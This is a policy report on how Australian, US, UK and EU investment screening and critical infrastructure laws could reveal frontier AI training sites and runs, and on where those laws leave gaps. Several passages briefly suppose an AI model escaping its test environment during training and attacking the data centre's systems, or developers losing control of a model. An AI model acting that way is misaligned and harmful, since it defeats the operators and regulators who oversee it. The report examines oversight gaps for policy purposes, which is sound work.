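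The exception is land in sensitive places. CFIUS can review the purchase or lease of property near listed military sites, and at or near certain ports and airports, even if the property is an empty field. It used this power against MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, which bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in June 2022 and installed cryptocurrency mining equipment there. Like an AI training site, a cryptocurrency mine houses many specialised computers and uses a great deal of power. MineOne didn't notify CFIUS, which heard about the site from a member of the public. President Biden ordered the company to sell the land in May 2024, almost two years after the purchase. Where filing is voluntary, a government may learn about a new site only after the computers are running, even if it has the power to review new construction.

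When parties do file, CFIUS answers a short declaration within 30 days. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and then 15 days for the President to decide. CFIUS can ask detailed questions about the investors, the business and its customers, and the parties have to answer quickly. In his February 2025 memorandum on an "America First Investment Policy", President Trump promised to work with Congress to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments, and singled out AI as a sensitive technology.

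Some US states restrict foreign ownership directly. A Texas law in force since September 2025 bars companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia from acquiring most kinds of real property, including the commercial and industrial land that data centres stand on. Florida has a similar law for property near military bases and critical infrastructure, and also requires some foreign owners to register property they already own. These laws may keep certain owners away from data centres, but they give a government very little information about the sites that are built, because owners from permitted countries do not have to file anything.

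### The United Kingdom

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. In 2022, for example, the government attached conditions when Epiris, a London private equity firm, bought Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services. This scope is unusual for foreign investment review, and in principle it makes the UK system a better source of information about domestic companies.

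A buyer must notify the government before its stake passes 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company active in any of 17 sensitive sectors. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void. The sectors include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure, each defined in detail. The AI sector covers companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models might well fall within that definition, but it could still raise billions of pounds by selling several stakes of less than 25% without any investor having to notify the government.

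The data infrastructure sector has mainly covered companies that house or run systems for specified public bodies. A training site with only private customers could fall outside it, much as in Australia. In July 2025, the UK government proposed revising the sectors to cover third-party data centres more generally. That would give officials notice of many more sales of data centre companies, including those between British owners.

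It would reveal less about new sites. A company that builds a data centre on land it has bought doesn't cross a shareholding threshold in another company, so the compulsory rules don't normally apply. The government can call in purchases of land and other assets for up to five years afterwards if it suspects a risk to national security, but it has to find out about them first.

In the year to March 2025, the government received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals for closer scrutiny and made 17 final orders, which block deals or impose conditions. Officials have 30 working days for the initial review. A full assessment can add 30 more, then another 45, so a difficult case may take about five months, or longer if the parties agree to an extension. The notification form mainly covers the parties, their owners, the stake being acquired and the target's activities in the 17 sectors.

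### The European Union

Each EU member state screens investments under its own law and makes its own decisions. The EU's 2019 screening regulation mainly sets up a system for sharing information. When a country screens a deal, it notifies the other member states and the European Commission, and they can comment. The notification includes the investor's ownership, the approximate value of the investment, the source of the money and what the target does. The regulation lists data processing and storage infrastructure and AI among the things governments may consider, but it doesn't require any country to screen investments in them.

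Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement in December 2025. It requires every member state to have a screening system that covers at least a set list of sectors, including AI, semiconductors and some critical digital infrastructure. It also covers deals inside the EU when the investor is ultimately under non-EU control, so an American or Chinese company could no longer avoid screening by investing through a subsidiary in, say, Luxembourg. Countries have a transition period of over a year after the regulation enters into force, so the new duties can't bind anyone before 2027.

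The agreed text leaves screening of greenfield projects largely to the member states, though Parliament had wanted to go further. Sweden and Denmark, which both host large data centres for American companies, already screen some new businesses in sensitive sectors, while many other countries screen only acquisitions. An investor choosing between European sites may therefore have to describe its plans to the government in one country but not another.

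### Who would have to file?

A hypothetical 300 MW data centre, built to train AI models and holding no government data, illustrates the differences.

| What happens | Australia | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company buys the finished site's operator | Compulsory above value thresholds | Reviewable, but filing often voluntary | Compulsory only if the operator is in a listed sector | Depends on the country until the new rules apply |
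| A foreign company buys land and builds the site | Depends on the land and the investor, otherwise voluntary | Outside review unless near a sensitive place | Voluntary, with power to call in | Compulsory in some countries |
| A domestic company builds it with domestic money | No filing | No filing | No filing duty | No filing |
| A foreign AI developer buys computing time there | No filing | No filing | No filing duty | No filing |

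The bottom two rows describe a large part of the AI industry. In the United States, American companies own most of the sites that matter, so CFIUS has little to review. Foreign investment review may be more useful to a country like Australia, where foreign companies are likely to provide much of the money for a frontier training site.

But even in Australia, the company training a model may never appear as an investor. Gilbert + Tobin reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to US$15 billion on 1.4 GW of capacity in Australian data centres, and wants to make the country its second-largest training location after the United States. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a ministerial briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the United States was then the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centres. Elsewhere it buys space in other companies'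 buildings.

If Anthropic does the same in Australia, the data centre's owner would file, and only if it is foreign and doing something that requires a filing. AirTrunk, one of the country's biggest operators, needed approval in 2024 when the American investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund agreed to buy it for more than A$24 billion. A hall that AirTrunk builds today for a new tenant might not need another approval. The length of the tenant's contract could matter, because Australian law treats a right to occupy land as an interest in land if it is likely to last more than five years. Renting a whole building for a decade might therefore count as an investment, but buying computing time from a cloud provider would not.

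The Australian government knows about Anthropic's plans anyway, because the company told it. The two signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026, in which Anthropic agreed to operate in line with the data centre expectations. Anthropic had a reason to talk to the government because it wanted things from it, including clarity on whether it could train on Australian copyright material. A developer that needed nothing from the government could rent the same data halls without disclosing its plans.

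### Conditions that outlast the deal

A single filing tells officials how the investor saw the project before the deal. Conditions on the approval can keep that information up to date. In Australia, these conditions bind the investor, as the law firm Macpherson Kelley points out. The government could in principle require a data centre's owner to report each new tenant above a certain size, the type and number of chips in each hall, and any large training run it knows about.

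Approval conditions can require investors to keep reporting, and CFIUS has enforced such a condition years after an approval. Model tax conditions that the Australian government published in 2016 required investors to report every year on their compliance. In the United States, T-Mobile accepted a national security agreement with CFIUS in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint, because its largest shareholder is German. The agreement required it to protect certain sensitive data and report unauthorised access. In 2024, CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile US$60 million for failing to prevent some incidents and failing to report some of them promptly.

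A&O Shearman describes a standard set of conditions for Australian data centres, which focus on restricting access to data and which investors negotiate to fit each transaction. Such a condition may require an owner to prevent its foreign parent from accessing customers' files. A strict enough condition could reduce visibility, because an owner with less access to its tenants' systems can tell the government less about them. A condition on AI training would have to require the owner to report facts it can get without reading anyone's data, such as tenants' names, chip counts and power use.

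Australia's certification scheme for data centres that host certain government data is another model. A&O Shearman explains that a certified provider may have to notify the authorities when its ownership, control, personnel or operations change, and may need to be certified again. Providers comply because they would lose their government tenants without the certificate. A private training campus doesn't need a certificate, so the same duty would have to come from an investment condition or a new law.

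Some governments have more freedom than others to write such conditions. Australian law leaves "national interest" undefined, so the Treasurer could probably justify a duty to report large training runs. CFIUS conditions have to address national security risks that arise from the transaction itself. CFIUS might defend a reporting duty for a site controlled by a rival state's company, but would struggle to impose one on a Canadian pension fund merely because the government wants to know more about AI. The UK government also has to tie its orders to a national security risk and keep them proportionate.

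Open-ended conditions also face political pressure. In a 2025 memorandum, President Trump said that mitigation agreements, the American term for these conditions, should generally consist of concrete actions that companies can finish within a set time, and he criticised "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations". A duty to report every training run for the life of a building is close to what he objected to. Australia's May 2026 policy is milder, but it also includes a plan to update or remove ineffective conditions on existing approvals.

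Even a well-written condition would bind only the investor who accepted it. If a Canadian fund had to report its data centre's tenants and chips every quarter, a developer that preferred privacy could rent an identical data centre from an Australian owner, who would not have to report anything.

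## Does Australia's critical infrastructure register cover AI training sites?

Australia's register of critical infrastructure leaves out most AI training sites. Under the SOCI Act, a data centre normally counts as critical only if its main customers are governments or organisations responsible for other critical infrastructure, and a company training an AI model is usually neither. In 2026 the government proposed classifying data centres by size instead. That would cover most commercial data centres, but perhaps not those that AI developers build for their own use.

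### Who registers and what they disclose

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, as it stood in April 2025, defines 22 classes of critical asset in 11 sectors. An asset in one of these classes generally has to be registered only once the Minister for Home Affairs has named it or its class in rules. Two kinds of organisation must then report to the Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs.

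For a data centre, the responsible entity is the company that owns or operates the site and sells data storage or processing there. It reports "operational information", which includes the site's location and the area it serves. It also gives the name, address and country of incorporation of every operator and the chief executive's name and citizenship, and describes the arrangements under which each operator runs all or part of the site.

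Direct interest holders must report as well. Much as in investment review, these are entities with a stake of at least 10%, or a smaller one that brings influence or control. They report the size of their stake, their powers over the asset, and whether the people they appoint to its governing body have direct access to the systems that run it. They must also name their own direct and indirect owners. If company A holds 10% of a direct interest holder and company B holds 10% of company A, the direct interest holder reports both. A lender that holds an interest only as security for a loan is exempt.

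An official reading these answers would know where a site is and who owns it in more detail than a permit or satellite image could provide. The listed items don't include the site's power capacity, the number of chips, the names of ordinary customers or the dates of any training run.

The deadlines are also long compared with AI training runs. When a site first becomes a critical infrastructure asset, its owners and operators have six months to register it. After that, they have 30 days to report any change that makes an earlier answer wrong or incomplete. By the earlier calculation, a 30 MW site full of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two months, so a company could finish a frontier-scale run before the site's first entry was due. The data centre definition also uses the present tense to describe how a provider uses a site, so it normally excludes a building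 still under construction.

A company that misses a deadline faces a civil penalty of up to 50 penalty units, or tens of thousands of dollars, which is very little compared with the cost of a large data centre. The Act also excuses a company that has used its "best endeavours" to obtain information and failed.

### Incidents, demands for information and extra duties

Part 2B of the Act requires a responsible entity to report cyber security incidents. The entity must report within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident that significantly affects the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if the effects are less serious or only likely. An incident occurs when someone accesses, alters or impairs computers or data without authority. A customer who has paid to train a model has that authority, so an ordinary training run never triggers a report.

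If the reporting rules covered the site, its responsible entity would probably have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours, because the Act counts harm to the confidentiality of information stored in an asset. The government might then learn that the site had held a valuable model, but only after the theft.

The Department of Home Affairs' consultation paper *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposes clarifying that an incident still counts when an AI system causes it. This would include cases where an authorised AI system becomes "materially uncontrolled" and harms the asset or connected systems. If a model in training escaped its test environment and damaged the data centre's own systems, the operator might therefore have to report it. Ordinary software faults and model errors would stay outside the definition.

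The Secretary's power to demand information is more promising. The Secretary can require a reporting entity or operator, by written notice, to provide information or documents that are relevant to a power or duty under the Act, or that may help in deciding whether to use a power. The company can't refuse on the ground that the answer might incriminate it, and it faces up to 150 penalty units for not complying. Before giving the notice, the Secretary must consider what compliance would cost.

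Officials deciding whether a registered data centre is important enough to need extra protection could reasonably ask who its largest tenants are and how many AI chips it holds, since both affect how attractive the site is to thieves and how much damage an outage would do. They would find it harder to justify a standing demand to be told about every training run, because each request for information has to relate to the Secretary's work under the Act. The power also applies only to assets that the Act already treats as critical infrastructure, so officials can't use it to search for training sites among other assets.

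An asset gets extra protection when the Minister privately declares it a "system of national significance", after considering how a serious incident there would affect the country's stability, defence or security. The government can then require the responsible entity to prepare a cyber incident response plan, hold exercises and check for vulnerabilities. It can also require the entity to send regular technical reports to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, or to install software that sends the agency system information automatically.

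That software is the closest the SOCI Act comes to continuous monitoring of a data centre's computers. Parliament wrote the power for cyber security, and it's unclear whether the data would reveal a training run. This may soon not matter, because the Department of Home Affairs proposes to repeal the system information duties, which it describes as difficult to operate and unused.

### Why section 12F leaves out most training sites

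Under section 12F, a data centre is critical only if its owner or operator sells data storage or processing commercially and uses the site "wholly or primarily" to serve governments or the responsible entities for other critical infrastructure, such as major banks and electricity networks. The service must also relate to business critical data, the same category that the investment rules use, and the provider must know that it is using the site in this way. Since a provider can't always tell what its customers store, section 12F requires the responsible entity for any critical asset to tell its provider when the service involves such data.

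A planned campus in Sydney shows how the test works. In December 2025 OpenAI and NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company, announced what they called a "hyperscale AI campus and large-scale GPU supercluster". Good Ancestors puts its size at 550 MW and its cost at $7 billion. If the whole 550 MW were rated IT load, the campus could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a week, even with H100s.

NEXTDC probably counts as a commercial provider, but the campus is unlikely to meet the Act's customer requirement. While OpenAI trains a model there, it is the main customer, and it is neither a government nor responsible for critical infrastructure. Good Ancestors concludes that the Act would probably not cover the campus, even if banks and government departments later used the finished model. This reading fits the wording of section 12F, since those banks and departments would be buying a service from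 OpenAI and might have no dealings with the data centre.

Whether the campus is covered could change with its tenants. NEXTDC's chief executive, Craig Scroggie, has said that it will provide computing for government, finance, defence, research and business. If qualifying customers took up most of the site, it could become a critical asset, then lose that status when they left. A single hall that served government might also qualify separately, because the Act's definition of an asset includes systems, computers and facilities. The register would then list the campus's address without covering OpenAI's halls next door.

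Good Ancestors also argues, less convincingly, that the phrase "business critical data" doesn't suit AI because a training site may hold only model weights, the numbers that make up a model. But a developer also has to bring in training data. Text gathered from the web almost certainly includes personal information about more than 20,000 people, which is enough to meet the definition, so the real obstacle to coverage is the type of customer.

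The government could already bring the campus under the Act without amending section 12F. The Minister can add an asset by rules after consulting the states and territories, or privately declare it critical if publicity would create a risk. Either way, the Minister must be satisfied that the asset is critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. For a campus that only trains models, the Minister would probably have to rely on national security.

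### The argument for covering training sites

Two non-profit groups asked the government to close this gap in December 2025, in submissions to an independent review of the Act by Dr Jill Slay. Good Ancestors proposed a new subsection of 12F for data centres that train or run general-purpose AI models intended for widespread use, regardless of who the data centres' customers are. Global Shield Australia's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2025) recommends much the same. Both groups suggested limiting coverage by model size, the compute used or the harm a failure could cause, and both wanted the Act to eventually cover AI models themselves.

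Global Shield Australia bases its main argument on Australia's dependence on AI. It describes four stages, from AI as an optional tool to AI as essential as electricity, and puts Australia between the second, in which businesses need AI to compete, and the third, in which most critical sectors build it into their operations. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so one fault could affect many services at once. A faulty model may also keep running and give subtly wrong answers for days before anyone notices, whereas ordinary software tends to crash visibly.

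Dependence is a weaker reason to cover sites that only train models, since hospitals can keep using the old model if a cooling failure stops a training run. The groups' better arguments are that an attacker could corrupt the training data, hide a harmful behaviour in the model or steal its weights during training. Global Shield Australia adds that developers might lose control of the model, and wants AI data centres' risk plans to address this.

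A threshold based on compute would identify frontier training more precisely than one based on megawatts, but it works badly as a trigger for registration. A data centre's operator knows its power capacity from the start but may not know how much compute a tenant has used, and that total passes the threshold only when much of the run is over. Officials would also have to know about the run before they could tell that the site should be on the register. Planned compute would be an earlier trigger, but only the developer knows the plan.

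Good Ancestors also suggests that registration would help the government identify dangerous customers. In one of its scenarios, a foreign actor rents GPUs at a Sydney data centre, trains a model for cyber attacks and uses it against Australian banks. Good Ancestors points out that a site outside the Act doesn't have to register "interest and control information" about customers renting compute.

A foreign actor who rents GPUs by the hour would not appear on the register, even if the data centre did. Direct interest holders provide interest and control information about their own stakes, and the SOCI Act defines an interest as a legal or equitable interest in the asset. A GPU renter has a contract for a service and owns no part of the data centre.

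A large tenant might appear in the register. A company that leases a whole building has a legal interest in it, and might count as a direct interest holder if the lease is substantial enough or gives it influence over how the site runs. A tenant that runs its own computers in a colocation hall could arguably also be an "operator", since the Act includes anyone who operates part of an asset. The responsible entity would then have to give the tenant's name. But the tenant arguably operates only its own machines, which would be a separate asset from the building. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's name would appear in an entry for the Sydney campus.

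The government could do more in an emergency than Good Ancestors claims. Good Ancestors says officials couldn't order the data centre to shut down the attacker's work because the site isn't critical infrastructure. But the power it cites, in section 35AQ, also covers any asset that relates to a critical infrastructure sector, and data storage and processing is one of those sectors. The Minister would have to authorise the order as reasonably necessary to respond to an incident affecting a critical asset, and an attack on a major bank's systems could well be such an incident. The order can require a company to act, but not to give the Secretary information.

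Slay conducted the review between November 2025 and January 2026, and the government tabled her report in Parliament on 24 March. According to the Department of Home Affairs, about 70% of the opinion she recorded described the Act as complex, confusing or duplicative. She supported looking further at several possible gaps, including AI infrastructure, the largest cloud services and assets under construction. The government accepted all six of her recommendations in principle. It was therefore trying to both simplify and extend the Act, which may help explain why it chose a simpler test than the one the two groups had asked for.

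### The 2026 proposal

Measure 8 of the consultation paper would replace the customer test in section 12F with four alternative ways for a data centre or service to qualify. The Department of Home Affairs wants providers to be able to work out their status from facts about their own business.

Size is the most important of these for AI training. The department suggests covering shared, colocation and other externally provided data centres with at least 1 MW of rated IT load. It based this starting point partly on a British proposal and asked whether it suits Australia. It notes that commercial sites typically range from about 15 MW to well over 100 MW, so a 1 MW threshold would probably cover most of them while leaving out small edge sites and office server rooms.

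Companies that sell cloud, hosting or backup services could qualify based on the size of their Australian business, whether or not they own the buildings. The department could measure this by revenue, customer numbers, data volume or number of employees. These measures suit an ordinary cloud provider better than a specialist in AI training. A company that rents 50,000 GPUs to a single foreign developer has one customer and may need few staff, so only revenue is likely to reflect its importance, and only if the rules count that revenue as Australian.

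The other two routes depend on government business. A provider could qualify by holding a certificate to host sensitive government data, or the Minister could designate a provider that supplies government and does not meet the other tests. Neither route would cover a private training campus with no government customers.

The NEXTDC campus would easily qualify by size. It would remain an externally provided site even if OpenAI occupied all of it, since NEXTDC would still provide the building. The department would treat several buildings as one data centre if they run as a single unit with shared power, cooling or security, so an operator couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into small halls.

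| Site | Section 12F today | Measure 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation site serving mainly government departments | Covered if it handles business critical data | Covered from 1 MW |
| NEXTDC campus used mainly by OpenAI | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Cloud provider with many kinds of customer | Depends on its main customers | Covered if its Australian business is large enough |
| Campus an AI developer owns and uses only for its own training | Not covered | Possibly not covered |

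The threshold is very low for the purpose of finding frontier training, so most registered sites would have nothing to do with AI. A complete list would still be useful to officials such as the Treasury officer who was looking for one in 2025. Under Measure 8, Home Affairs would have the names and owners of most sites, and the Act lets it share register information with officials responsible for foreign investment.

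The register might still not show the size of each site. Measure 8 uses rated IT load to decide which sites are covered, but the operational information listed in the Act doesn't include that figure. Unless the government added it to the register, an official might know that a site exceeded 1 MW but not whether it had 2 MW or 550 MW.

The proposal wouldn't bring the information much earlier either. The department describes a data centre as a facility that "houses, connects and operates" computing equipment, which a building site doesn't do. It also asks whether rated IT load should mean the capacity in the design, the equipment installed, the power contracted or the power in operation. The choice makes little difference for a huge campus, since its first hall would pass 1 MW on any of these measures. The government would have to cover planned sites explicitly to get notice before construction.

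### A developer's own campus

The Department of Home Affairs says the size test is not aimed at "internal enterprise systems used solely for the owner's own purposes". This makes sense for a retailer that keeps stock records in its own server room, but the same words could describe the largest kind of training site. If OpenAI bought the Sydney campus from NEXTDC and used it only to train its own models, the site might fall outside the Act, even though the computers and the risks would be the same.

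The exclusion's reach will depend on the final wording. A court might decide that a 500 MW campus isn't an "internal enterprise system" in any normal sense. A developer that also ran a chatbot for paying customers from the site would find it harder to claim that it used the site solely for its own purposes. It might also qualify as a service provider if its Australian business were large enough. The clearest gap is a site used only to train models that the developer then runs elsewhere.

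Corporate structure could matter too. The department could perhaps call the site externally provided if one subsidiary owned the building and rented it to another, but not if a single company owned everything. A developer that wanted privacy would therefore have a reason to keep everything in one company.

The gap may be small for now. OpenAI chose NEXTDC as its partner in Sydney, and Anthropic was buying space in other companies' buildings everywhere outside the United States, so both would probably use sites that Measure 8 covers. But Google and Meta train models in data centres they built for themselves in the United States, and they or others could do the same in Australia.

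The Minister's existing power to add individual assets may not solve the problem. The asset has to relate to a critical infrastructure sector, and the SOCI Act defines the data sector as the part of the economy that provides storage or processing services. A company that trains models only for itself isn't obviously providing such a service.

Another of the department's proposals, Measure 14, could help by creating a class of critical research assets, which could include sensitive research outside universities. If the rules named frontier AI as a sensitive field and the developer met a national security test, its campus might qualify as a research asset. A simpler solution would be to stop excluding owner-occupied sites above a certain size. Very few companies other than AI developers and the big cloud providers would need 30 MW for their own computers, so the change would add few unwanted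 entries. The government's separate plan for AI standards would instead address the gap by placing duties on organisations that train large models.

### Could the register ask about chips and tenants?

The Act currently lists most of the information that goes on the register. In Measure 2, the Department of Home Affairs proposes that the Act set only broad categories and that ministerial rules specify the details for each class of asset. One category would cover key systems, key suppliers and material dependencies that affect an asset's operation, control or continued functioning. The official form could cover only what the rules prescribe.

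The Minister doesn't have to wait for this reform, because the current Act already allows rules that add items to the list of operational information. Those rules must stay within the Act's purpose of managing risks to critical infrastructure, and a court could strike down a rule that had no real connection with those risks.

Rated IT load and the number and type of AI chips should pass this test. They describe the asset itself and affect how much power and cooling it needs and how attractive it is to thieves. Under Measure 2, it would be hard to argue that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs is not a key system.

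It is less clear whether a rule could cover the names of major tenants. A tenant is a customer, so it doesn't count as a key supplier. But if one developer rents 80% of a site, the site depends on that developer for most of its income, and the developer may control most of the machines. The government could reasonably call this a material dependency. It would struggle to say the same of a customer renting 1%, so a lawful rule would probably need a threshold, such as a tenant using more than a fifth of the site's power.

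A rule requiring notice of planned training runs would be the most open to challenge, because it would concern the tenant's business and only indirectly the building. The government could argue that a site becomes a more attractive target while it holds a valuable unfinished model. That argument may justify requiring disclosure of whether a site hosts large-scale training. It is a weaker basis for requiring the size and dates of each run, unless Parliament first added knowledge of AI training to the Act's purposes.

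Even if the government can lawfully ask which chips are installed at a site, a colocation company may not know what its tenants have installed, and the "best endeavours" exception would excuse it if it tried and failed to find out. The government would do better to ask the tenant, which Measure 17 might make possible. The measure would require "relevant operators", who have practical control over an asset or a critical function, to register and cooperate directly. The department has outside contractors and managed service providers in mind, but a developer running its own cluster in a rented hall arguably has the same kind of control.

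The rules would also need shorter deadlines. Under Measure 2 the Minister could list changes that companies must report and set a different deadline for each. Thirty days may be fast enough for a change of shareholder, but a new tenant occupying the whole Sydney campus could finish a 10²⁶ run about three weeks before a 30-day notice was due.

Even with a one-day deadline, the government would be notified only after the tenant had arrived or the chips were in place. Part 2D of the Act already provides a model for earlier notice. It requires companies responsible for critical telecommunications assets to notify the government of certain changes, both proposed and completed, that could make it harder to keep the asset secure. A similar duty for large data centres could require an operator to report a major new tenant or a large delivery of AI chips when it signed the contract, which would usually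 be months before training could begin.

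## What must data centre operators in the UK and EU report?

British and European security laws mainly require data centre operators to identify themselves and report incidents, which gives governments little information about a training run. An EU energy efficiency law provides more information about a site's computing capacity, because operators must report how much power their computers can draw and how much electricity they used. But operators report only once a year, and most appear to have missed the first deadline.

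### The UK's designation and its Bill

In September 2024, the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside water, energy and the emergency services. This policy status affects how much attention and help the sector gets from officials, but it doesn't oblige any company to report anything. According to the UK government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the sector still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

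The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place legal duties on data centres by extending the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 to them. The regulations already cover cloud providers and essential services such as electricity and water.

The Bill is not yet law. The government introduced it in November 2025, and UK Parliament's list of the Bill's papers, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, dates its third reading in the Commons to 16 June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to consider the Commons' response. After the Bill passes, ministers must still make secondary legislation to bring the data centre duties into force. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from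 hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the legislation has been in development for more than five years. At the growth rate given earlier, the largest training runs have grown more than a thousandfold in that time.

### Shared and owner-occupied sites

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) uses rated IT load to determine which data centres it covers. A data centre that serves other companies is covered if its load is at least 1 MW. The threshold is 10 MW for a data centre run "on an enterprise basis", meaning that its sole purpose is to provide IT services for the business of the company that owns or manages it.

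A developer that builds a 500 MW campus and uses it only to train its own models would have to register in the UK, but might fall outside Australia's proposed rules. The UK's approach is better for finding training runs, since some of the largest developers own the buildings they train in.

Corporate structure also matters less in the UK, because a frontier campus is far above either threshold that could apply. If one subsidiary owned the building and rented it to another, the site might count as shared, which would lower the threshold from 10 MW to 1 MW. Dividing the campus into small halls wouldn't put it below the threshold, because the Bill, like Australia's proposal, allows a group of structures to count as one data centre.

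The 10 MW threshold could still miss some substantial runs. On the assumptions used earlier, a developer with a 9 MW site full of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about six and a half weeks at 8-bit precision, without having to register. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the likely size of the largest runs today, would take the same site more than six years.

The two thresholds make more sense for preventing outages than for finding training runs. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records the government telling the Commons committee that it had set the thresholds to capture the data centres whose disruption would do the most damage. A failure at a shared site can affect hundreds of customers at once, while one at a company's own site mostly affects that company. But a frontier training run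 needs a great many chips working on one job, so a site with a single user deserves at least as much attention as a site of the same size with hundreds of customers.

It is also unclear how to measure the load of a partly filled site. The Bill defines rated IT load as the maximum electrical power available to the IT equipment in the data centre, while the UK Government describes it as the power supply to installed equipment during normal operation. Suppose a developer has 100 MW available at its own campus but has installed only 8 MW of computers. The first definition could require it to register now, while the second might not require it to register until it installs more. The first would be more useful for learning about such sites early.

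### What the regulator would learn

The Bill originally made Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the technology secretary joint regulators of data centres. The government later amended it to make Ofcom the sole regulator. An operator would be designated when it meets the threshold, and would then have three months to notify Ofcom.

In its first notice, the operator gives only its name, address and contact details, its nominated representatives, and whatever else Ofcom needs to serve documents on it. It must also report significant changes to these details. The UK Government's list doesn't include the site's exact capacity, its owners, its tenants or its chips. The address is the company's, so it may be an office in London even if the data centre is in Northumberland.

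Australia's register gives much more information about ownership, since it includes direct and indirect owners. But an official could not learn from either country's reports whether a training run was planned. The UK's three-month deadline and Australia's six-month deadline are also both long enough for a developer to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run before the notice is due.

British officials would learn little from a register of the main operators. Ten companies earn 80% of the sector's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity, so the government could already contact most of the important ones. The register would add smaller operators and companies with large private sites, which are harder to find.

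Ofcom could learn far more by using the powers it would have to demand information, inspect sites, interview staff and enter premises to examine the infrastructure. It could fine companies that refused, with daily fines for continuing breaches. An inspector walking through a data hall would probably recognise rows of liquid-cooled GPU cabinets, and could ask who owned them.

These powers are for checking whether operators are meeting their security duties, so they have much the same limit as the Australian power to demand information. Ofcom could more easily justify asking about chips and large tenants than about planned training runs.

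Ministers could expand what operators must routinely report without another Act, because the Bill lets them add categories of information through secondary legislation. They intend to consult on targeted information requirements for data centres. If operators also had to report rated IT load, site addresses and the names of tenants that use a large share of the power, the government could map British computing capacity instead of only holding a list of contacts. It would then know where a training run could happen and who might be behind it, but not when it would start.

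The Bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated companies when a threat to computer systems endangers national security, with supporting powers to gather information and carry out inspections. Ministers might use these powers if they suspected that spies were stealing a model from a British data centre. Ministers would first need to know about the threat, so the powers are a poor way to discover training runs.

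The Bill makes the Information Commission responsible for cloud providers, so a provider that owns its data centres might be regulated by Ofcom for the buildings and by the Commission for the service. A service counts as cloud computing only if it offers a shareable pool of computers that customers can use on demand and scale up or down as they need. A service that dedicates 50,000 GPUs to one developer for three years may not meet that definition. The building would still be covered, but possibly neither regulator would routinely ask about the contract that links the developer to the chips.

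### Incidents and ordinary training

Operators would have to report a data centre incident to Ofcom if it had, or could have had, a significant impact on the security or operation of the systems behind the service, on the continuity of the service, or in the UK more generally. Secondary legislation will set out how to judge significance. According to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with cyber security and resilience bill*, operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both.

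An operator has nothing to report when a training run goes well. Most runs that go badly also give it nothing to report, because the faults that slow training usually affect the tenant's machines without disrupting the building's service. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 GPUs in 2024, its engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and restarted the work from saved copies of the model. A colocation operator supplying power and cooling to those machines could have met its contract throughout and might never have heard about the interruptions.

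Incident reports are also a biased sample, so a government that used them to locate AI training would mostly find poorly maintained sites. An operator with unreliable cooling might file several reports a year, while a well-run site could host repeated frontier training runs and file none.

Incident reports could occasionally identify a developer by accident. After submitting the full report, an operator must identify the customers likely to have been harmed and inform them. If a power failure stopped a large training run, the operator would have to contact the tenant, and Ofcom could ask for the list of customers. Officials would then know who was using the site and roughly how much of it had failed, but not whether the tenant was training a model or running one for users.

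As under the Australian proposal, an operator could also have to report a model that escaped during training and attacked the data centre's network, if the effect was significant enough. The Bill defines incidents broadly, including events that are merely capable of harming computer systems. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing the definition to events "likely" to cause harm and removing near misses for data centres. This would reduce the number of trivial reports, but it would also remove some early warnings of such attacks.

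The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes two other proposals that bear on training sites. Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom include a data centre below the thresholds if its failure would seriously affect the economy or daily life, taking particular account of its customers and links to essential services. A small site that trains models and serves nobody would rarely qualify. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones also proposed letting ministers take powers to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Operators of sites used to train or run AI would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication channels and hold regular exercises. They would therefore have to find out whether their tenants were training AI, and officials would learn which sites were involved when operators set up the channels.

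The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier wherever it is based, and ministers could inspect the developer and require it to test its models.

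Even if Smith is right, the government would normally reach a developer only after an essential service had started using one of its models. That would be too late for the training run that produced the model, though officials might then ask about the next one. A new developer with no customers would stay out of reach.

### The EU's security directives

EU directives set goals that member states must meet through their national laws. NIS2, the main directive on cyber security, covers data centre and cloud providers. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for missing the deadline.

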